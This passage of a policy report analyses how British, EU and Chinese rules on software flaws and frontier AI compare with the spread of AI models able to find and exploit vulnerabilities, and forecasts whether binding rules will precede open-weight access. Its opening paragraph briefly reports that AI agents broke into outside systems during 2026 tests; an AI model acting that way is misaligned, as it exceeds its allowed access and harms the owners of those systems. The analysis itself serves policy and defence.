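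The government began to add provisions on AI in the autumn. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On 12 October, Narayan announced plans for amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents and near misses. AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests in 2026, and ministers cite these breaches as a reason to act.

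Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told IT Pro that the October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Incident reporting might apply only to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack, not to the company whose model carried it out.

A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect and test the systems of AI companies anywhere in the world.

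Polo's and Smith's criticisms are compatible, because Polo spoke before the government tabled the clause and because a broad power can still lead to weak rules if ministers choose not to use it. The secondary legislation will decide which companies must report, what they must report and how much ministers can inspect.

The bill has attracted many other proposals. The government alone has put forward 64 amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Tarassenko proposed three on legal powers for AISI. Lord Birt wants a single regulator for cyber resilience, because the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and leaves out much of the economy. The government has rejected that idea.

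The bill was with the House of Lords in October, about 11 months after its introduction. Even after it passes, the AI provisions will need further rules before companies have definite duties. A separate National Cyber Action Plan has also been slow. In their letter of 15 April, ministers promised it "shortly", and on 12 October, 180 days later, Narayan said it would appear soon.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

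The EU already has many of the rules Britain is debating. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, from phones and routers to ordinary software. The European Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, more than two years before Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite.

The Act could come so early because its main duties concern the state of the product and do not depend on who or what finds a flaw. According to Mondaq's summary, a maker must assess security risks throughout development, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and release security updates for new ones without delay. A maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. If many makers comply, maintainers should receive more reports with fixes.

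Article 14 of the Act sets a stricter timetable once attackers are using a flaw:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, the maker sends an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours it sends general information about the flaw, the exploit and any measures that users can take.
3. Within 14 days of having a fix or a workaround, it sends a final report.

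Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on sale. The other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Companies that break the central rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's lag behind AI can be positive or negative, depending on the stage:

| Stage of the Act | Date | Months after XBOW's results, June 2025 | Months after GLM-5.3's weights, August 2026 |
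|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | September 2022 | −33 | −47 |
| Entry into force | December 2024 | −6 | −20 |
| Reporting of exploited flaws | September 2026 | 15 | 1 |
| Full application | December 2027 | 30 | 16 |

A rule that a government proposes years before a technology appears can still take effect after the technology is freely available. Makers needed time to change how they design and test products, so a long transition was reasonable in 2022. In hindsight, the EU gave the latest date to the most useful duty, which is to fix flaws without delay. That duty directly addresses the backlog, but it starts 16 months after anyone could download GLM-5.3. The 24-hour rule leaves out almost all the flaws AI is finding, because only about 1.3% of flaws come under attack.

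The Act does not cover volunteers who maintain open-source code without commercial aims. This spares them duties they could not meet, but it also leaves them without direct help from the Act in dealing with the thousands of unfixed flaws that AI has found.

In October 2023, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that the reporting duty would give governments a store of unfixed flaws, which spies or criminals might steal and officials might misuse. The final text lets national teams delay passing on a report for good security reasons. Some risk remains, but the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker already knows.

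Other EU laws apply to organisations that use software. Under the NIS2 directive, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant incidents within 24 hours, and board members can be personally liable for failures in managing cyber risk. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets similar duties for banks and other financial companies. Mondaq expects regulators to ask whether companies have adapted their testing and patching to AI, so these laws may become stricter in practice without being amended.

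### What the AI Act asks of the largest models

The EU's AI Act deals with the models themselves. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Article 55 gives the developers of such models four main duties:

- They have to evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave.
- They have to assess systemic risks and reduce them.
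- They have to record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.
- They have to protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The introductory text of the EU's AI Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the possible risks and mentions the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

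These duties began on 2 August 2025, eight months before Mythos Preview, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that companies use in hiring, but not the duties on the largest models.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. No British or American regulator had a comparable standing power in 2026, since the US order in June relied on export law. But the Act does not require approval before release, so the Commission would normally use this power after a model is on sale.

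The Act has seriously limited power over open-weight models once they are published. It exempts open models from some paperwork, but those that pose systemic risk must still meet the four duties above. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in the EU should therefore have to assess the model's cyber skills. If the assessment is poor, the Commission can fine the company or tell European hosting services to remove the model. It cannot recall copies already downloaded, so the Act is better suited to influencing what developers do before publication.

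### China's reporting rules and the GLM-5.3 delay

Since 1 September 2021, rules from three Chinese government bodies have required companies to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about software flaws in their own network products within two days of learning of them. The duty applies even if no attacker knows about the flaw, which is the main difference from the EU's Act.

The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing details of a flaw before a fix is available, and researchers may not give unpublished information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The government encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the state but does not formally require it.

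Those who find flaws can face strong pressure to report them to the ministry promptly. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the maintainers, as is usual. The ministry learned of the flaw about two weeks later and then suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months for failing to report it promptly.

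The Chinese government can use these reports to warn the operators of important systems early, but it could also use them for attack. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how the ministry shares reports with organisations connected to China's civilian intelligence service. This shows that spies have the opportunity to exploit the reports, though it does not prove that they have exploited any particular one.

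AI makes China's existing rules on reporting software flaws more valuable to the state, without any new law. If a Chinese supplier uses GLM-5.3 to search its own products and finds 200 flaws, it has to report all 200 within two days, probably long before it has fixed them.

China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. They add an article on AI, in which the state promises to support research and computing infrastructure, develop ethical standards and strengthen the monitoring of risks. They also raise the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. The article on AI sets general aims but no rules on how developers should test a model's cyber skills or when they may publish its weights.

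Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Baptista and Chen report this as the company's own decision, and no official role is known. Officials may have had some private influence, since Chinese companies rarely publicise such contacts. But Z.ai then published the weights in full, so any official who wanted to keep the model's cyber capabilities out of circulation did not succeed.

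Z.ai also presented the release in a way that fits China's policy of encouraging open models. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools. It planned an "Open Source Shield" to audit selected projects and said only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees this as a sign that Chinese developers are managing the risks of open weights more carefully. That may be true of the weeks before release, but verification does little to restrict people who run the weights themselves.

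### Joint warnings and financial supervisors

On 22 June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI models that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away, Axios reports. The warning came 76 days after Mythos Preview and 68 days after Britain's letter. The US order had cut off the other four countries' citizens from Anthropic's strongest models ten days earlier, and most of those restrictions were still in place.

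Some members had already given their own advice. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume that attackers would trail frontier models by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agency argued that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. If it was relying on tests like the ones by AISLE's founder, the evidence was weaker than it suggested, because those tests gave the models the relevant function in advance. Its conclusion was still prudent for defenders, and GLM-5.3's results in August largely confirmed it for browser exploits.

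NCSC New Zealand advised developers to use frontier models before each software update to review their code, including the open-source components they rely on. It also told organisations to patch often, starting with systems exposed to the internet, and to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. In May, Britain and Australia signed an agreement between their AI institutes on security risks. The UK Government presented the agreement as a way to keep ahead of threats that no country can handle alone.

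Within days of Anthropic's announcement, the Bank of England and the Treasury had arranged to meet the following week to discuss the threat to the financial sector, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Banks are attractive targets, and their supervisors already have the power to demand better security without waiting for a law on AI. The G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries and central banks, had published a statement on AI and cybersecurity in the autumn of 2025, but the statement set no rules.

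In September Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He intends to make this the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency. President Trump called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme". Without American support, other countries could still agree on how to share warnings and fixes, but they could hardly control access to models that American companies develop.

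### Actions outside the United States

| Jurisdiction | Action | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Companies report flaws in their products to the state within two days | In force since 1 September 2021 | Binding |
| EU | AI Act duties for the largest models | Since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Binding, with fines |
| Britain | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Introduced 12 November 2025; AI amendment tabled 19 October 2026 | None until it becomes law |
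| China | Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Binding, but only general aims on AI |
| Britain | AISI's test of Mythos Preview | By 15 April 2026 | None |
| Britain | Ministers' letter to business leaders | 15 April 2026 | None |
| Britain | NCSC advice on the patch wave | 1 May 2026 | None |
| Britain and Australia | Agreement between AI institutes | May 2026 | No duties for companies |
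| Britain | AI search of published government code | Results by 15 June 2026 | None |
| Five Eyes | Joint warning | 22 June 2026 | None |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of exploited flaws | From 11 September 2026 | Binding, with fines |
| EU | Cyber Resilience Act, full application | From 11 December 2027 | Binding from that date, with fines |

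## Forecasting whether rules will arrive before wide access

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, which is easy to forecast because the date is written into the law. It is much harder to forecast when someone will publish an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, or when a law that has not yet been passed will take effect. Whether rules will come before wide access depends on both forecasts, and an error in either can change the answer.

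### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast capability is to extend a fitted curve, such as AISI's curve for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. At the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, an eightfold increase would take 24 months. At the 4.7-month doubling time it estimated in February 2026, the same increase would take 14 months. Two months later, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, so a forecast based on either curve would have been too low. AISI had never offered its curves as predictions.

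A fitted curve also changes slowly after a jump in AI capability, so a forecaster who waits for the trend to change will notice the jump late. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data on software tasks, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

Benchmark scores need an S-shaped curve because they cannot rise above 100%. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast them in two steps. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time, then a curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

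rating = a × release date + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × rating + d))

Here a, b, c and d are constants fitted to past results. When Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on older data from 38 models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. But some of these tests used forecasts only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy a year or more ahead.

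*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people tried the same task without a formula. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the actual results. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag contests, SWE-bench Verified tests software repairs, and RE-Bench tests AI research, with a score of 1 for human experts.

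| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Both forecasts were too low on the cyber benchmark and too high on software repairs. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than they expected because their data came mostly from models that predated reasoning models. Some of the survey's respondents wrongly assumed that Cybench would stay hard, and many wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The staff of the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting rapid progress, did particularly well on Cybench, but some expected too much progress on the other two benchmarks, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress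 in 2026*.

Pimpale and colleagues also expected Cybench scores to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from eight months earlier (April 2026) to 28 months later (April 2029). AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, solved nearly all the tasks when it had 30 tries at each, and that Mythos Preview solved them all on the first try. Scores therefore reached 90% before the interval began if 30 tries are allowed, or at its very start if only one is.

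### Adding the lag to a closed model's date

A forecaster can estimate when open-weight models will catch up by adding the lag seen in earlier cases to the date of the newest closed model. With AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, the method predicted an open-weight match for Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, so the method worked for browser exploits. AISI's older range of 6 to 10 months would have given October at the earliest. The success was partly luck, because AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat April's jump.

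It is too early to judge how well the method forecasts the spread of AI's ability to find flaws in long-audited code. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results on this in May 2026. An open-weight model would match them between late September and late December 2026 if the lag is 4 to 7 months, or in July 2027 if it is the 13.7 months that Lbath and colleagues measured for expert-level discovery. No open-weight model had matched them by 7 November.

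The same method can be applied to GPT-6 Astra, which AISI was testing by 28 September 2026. With a lag of four to eight months, an open-weight model would match it between the end of January and the end of May 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI take effect before then, but neither requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The EU's full duties on software makers start to apply at least six months after that period.

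Companies' and commentators' predictions about closed competitors had a mixed record. Anthropic expected many companies to develop models like Mythos within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled*, an April 2026 newsletter article, predicted that two or three American companies would have the capability within about six weeks. GPT-5.5 came close on AISI's tests within weeks, which supports the newsletter's prediction, but OpenAI's slower progress on the harder CyScenarioBench supports Anthropic's.

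An accurate description of what AI can do now can also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Drew Dennison of Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building exploits. That was fair at the time, but GLM-5.3 came close within weeks. In November 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs* found that AI could not yet carry out full cyber operations by itself. By August 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?* concluded that models outside a small closed group could break into a weakly defended company network from start to finish.

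Some official and corporate forecasts are too vague to check. In June 2026, the Five Eyes warned that powerful AI models for cyberattacks were "only months away" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*). In April, OpenAI wrote that advanced cyber-capable AI would almost certainly become available worldwide. Both statements look right so far, but without a date and a test it is hard to see what would have proved them wrong.

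### Forecasting laws

Forecasting a new law usually starts with a base rate, the share of similar bills that passed before. In recent US Congresses, about 2% of bills became law. That figure is too low for a bill with strong support, and it doesn't count proposals that pass as part of a larger bill. The three federal proposals on frontier AI compete for the same votes and could merge, so it is probably a mistake to treat their chances as independent. If they were independent and each had a 3% chance, the chance that at least one passed would be about 9%.

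The start date of a law that has already passed is a better guide, though legislators can move it. The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models began on schedule, but the EU postponed the first group of the Act's high-risk duties by 16 months.

Officials' promises are even less reliable, as Britain's overdue National Cyber Action Plan shows. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to keep taking control of frontier AI through hasty measures that they often reverse in part but never entirely. The June order against Anthropic fits this description. Leicht may well be right about the direction, but that doesn't help forecast when a particular rule will arrive.

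Expert panels can combine knowledge that no formula includes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that asking the same questions repeatedly shows how experts respond to events, but that the wording of the questions can change their answers substantially. For example, a panel might give one answer when asked whether Congress will pass a law by 2028, but imply a different answer when asked which year the law will pass.

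Prediction markets and forecasting sites update more often, but a question with few participants is weak evidence. On Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, only nine forecasters produced the estimate of 82.6%, which almost exactly matched the result. The estimate is undated, so they may have made it when the answer was nearly known. An undated copy of a betting market on the same question gives a 20% chance to the range that contained the result and 42% to higher scores.

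Graded forecasts of AI legislation are rare. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own predictions and marked as correct its prediction that regulators would scrutinise AI partnerships. It gave itself partial credit for predicting an American backlash against data centres. The backlash became a campaign issue, but the report had also predicted that it would affect the 2026 election results. Neither forecast was about whether a law would pass, which is harder to predict than attention from regulators or voters.

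The 2025 survey suggests that people may overestimate political pressure for rules. Its median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The same respondents underestimated progress on Cybench. If these errors are typical, forecasters will tend to expect rules too early and capabilities too late. One survey can't establish that the errors are typical, and public concern is only one cause of new laws.

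### Combining the two forecasts

The following calculation uses invented probabilities for illustration. A closed model gains a new cyber capability. An open-weight model matches it after 4, 7 or 10 months, and a binding rule takes effect after 3, 9 or 18 months. The three times in each set are equally likely, and the two delays are independent.

| Open-weight lag | Rule after 3 months | Rule after 9 months | Rule after 18 months |
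|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Rule first | Model first | Model first |
| 7 months | Rule first | Model first | Model first |
| 10 months | Rule first | Rule first | Model first |

The rule comes first in four of the nine equally likely cases, or 44%. Three of those four depend on a rule within three months, which in practice probably requires an emergency order. If the government can use only ordinary legislation, the rule takes 9 or 18 months and comes first in one case out of six, or 17%. More generally, if p is the chance of an emergency order within three months,

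chance that the rule comes first = p + (1 − p) / 6

With p at one third, this gives the original 44%. With p at one tenth, it gives 25%.

An emergency order must also still be in force when the weights come out. The US government lifted its June order against Anthropic 59 days before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. If half of all emergency orders ended before the weights came out, the 44% would fall to 28%.

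The two times are also unlikely to be independent, because a striking new model may both worry officials and encourage competitors. SC Media reports that within about three months of Anthropic's announcement, a Chinese security company and the Japanese developer Sakana AI had both advertised systems by comparing them with Mythos. If the shortest lag always comes with the fastest rule, the middle lag with the middle rule, and the longest with the slowest, the rule comes first only in the fastest case, so its chance of doing so falls to 33%.

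That version keeps the original times and changes only which ones occur together. A shock could also shorten the times themselves:

| What the shock changes | Chance that the rule comes first |
|---|---|
| Halves both times | 44% |
| Halves only the time to a rule | 67% |
| Halves only the open-weight lag | 22% |

A shock can change whether rules or wide access comes first only if it speeds up governments and developers by different amounts. If it halves both times, the order stays the same. A wave of attacks might speed up governments more. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that included flaws in PHP and GitLab. CISA set an urgent deadline for dealing with the PHP flaws, but Congress passed no law on frontier models.

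The illustration probably overstates the chance that new legislation will arrive in time. Nine months would be unusually fast for a major law, and a ten-month lag is longer than most recent test results suggest. The illustration understates the chance for governments that already have the necessary powers, because they can respond within days. The best way to improve the odds is therefore to pass the rule before the capability appears.

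### Powers that a capability test triggers

A legislature could now pass a law whose duties begin only when a model reaches a stated level of cyber skill, so the slow work of drafting and voting would already be done by then. If a closed model reached that level on the official test on 1 March and the regulator took two weeks to confirm the result, the developer's duties would begin on 15 March, probably well before an open-weight model caught up.

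Companies have tried voluntary rules. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe cyber risks. By August 2026, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest level. OpenAI responded with isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. The two assessments were 16 months apart, less time than many laws take to go from proposal to enforcement.

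OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had classified the model as Critical, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The same day, OpenAI announced a $1 billion programme of credits, access and training, not cash. The release need not have broken OpenAI's framework, which ties a Critical rating to safeguards. But a law triggered by such a rating would have to state exactly what follows, such as a delay, an outside audit or a ban on publishing the weights.

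Voluntary thresholds are also uneven. In February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy had no formal cyber threshold, although the company tested Claude Opus 4.6's cyber skills and added safeguards. Lbath and colleagues note that companies mostly use internal tests to judge whether a model has crossed their thresholds. A legal trigger would need an outside body to run the test or at least check it.

### Where to set the threshold

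A threshold has to specify which skill counts. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into exploits, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on offensive tasks. A threshold based on exploits could exclude Opus 5, while one based on finding flaws would include it even though it is useful mainly to defenders. OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it can build working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" complex intrusions. The second condition is sensible, but people could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful assistance.

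Chance can decide whether a law covers a model whose ability is close to the law's threshold. Suppose a law applies to models that exploit at least 21 of 41 flaws, with one attempt at each. A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach 21 about a quarter of the time, and a model with a rate of 55% would fall short about as often. Testing more flaws, with more attempts at each, would reduce such errors. The regulator could also set the threshold below the level it considers dangerous, though the law would then cover some harmless models.

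Tests can become useless quickly. The best Cybench score was 35% when the 2025 survey began. By February 2026, Anthropic considered the test too easy to track progress, AI World reports. If a law passed in 2025 had named Cybench, it would have needed a new test within about a year. When models score near a test's maximum, the test can also hide real differences between them, as Epoch AI found when it compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5.

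The law should therefore describe the dangerous capability and let a technical body choose the tests. This gives that body considerable power, and companies will reasonably want to know what it measures. It could publish the types of task and its scoring rules while keeping the tasks themselves secret, so developers cannot train on them.

### Standing tests before release

Governments can save further time by keeping test staff, simulated networks and agreements with developers ready before a new model arrives. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint published on 21 October 2026, supports stronger public institutions for evaluating models before release. It also calls for governments to set basic rules now, which they can tighten as capabilities grow. This approach makes sense because forecasts are so unreliable, although OpenAI has an interest in rules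 it finds acceptable.

Tests before release can miss abilities that appear later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside researchers have used better harnesses to reveal more cyber skill than pre-release tests had found. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview also did better in AISI's tests. A testing rule should therefore cover major updates and new harnesses, not just the first release.

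Foreign open-weight models are harder to test in time, but it can be done. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model became available to download. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the UK AISI / CAISI evaluation came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The institutes could warn defenders before the weights were due, but they had no power to make Moonshot delay the release.

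### Planning for open-weight parity

Foreign open weights are the most serious problem for any rule about access. In the worked example, a trigger that takes effect within two weeks comes first in all nine cases. But if there is only a one-in-four chance that the first open-weight match comes from a developer the rule can bind, the chance that a binding rule is in place for that developer is 25%, however quickly the government acts.

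*GPT-5 at CTFs* recommends restricting releases of open-weight models. A government could impose this restriction on its own developers, and several governments acting together could cover more of the market. The restriction would fail if a capable developer outside the agreement kept releasing open-weight models.

Rules on closed models also burden defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers will avoid closed models, where companies can watch and block them, and use open-weight models that are only months behind. Saxe wants the strongest closed models to be widely available with monitoring, and American companies to publish more open weights. Jaya Baloo, an executive at AISLE, accepts in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026) that restrictions can make things harder for attackers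 and gain time. But she compares them to the 1990s export controls on encryption, which she says mainly delayed defenders. Her company benefits from wide access, but the concern is reasonable.

Both arguments are stronger against long restrictions than against a few months of early access for defenders. Saxe's proposal to publish more open weights is harder to justify, because it would shorten the time defenders have to install fixes.

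Governments can plan on the assumption that open-weight models will soon match each new closed model. When a closed model passes the official test, the government would require operators of essential services to be ready within four months. These operators might have to repair their most exposed systems, replace software that no longer receives updates, and show that they can install an urgent fix within three days. Suppliers would get early access to the closed model to search their own code, and open-source maintainers would get money and staff to handle the vulnerability reports.

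These duties apply to organisations the government can regulate, so they do not depend on cooperation from Z.ai or any other foreign developer. If the open-weight model takes ten months instead of four, operators will have paid for some work earlier than necessary, but the repairs will still protect them. If it arrives after two months, the most exposed systems should already be first in the queue for repair. Paying for the work at small hospitals and water companies is a harder problem.
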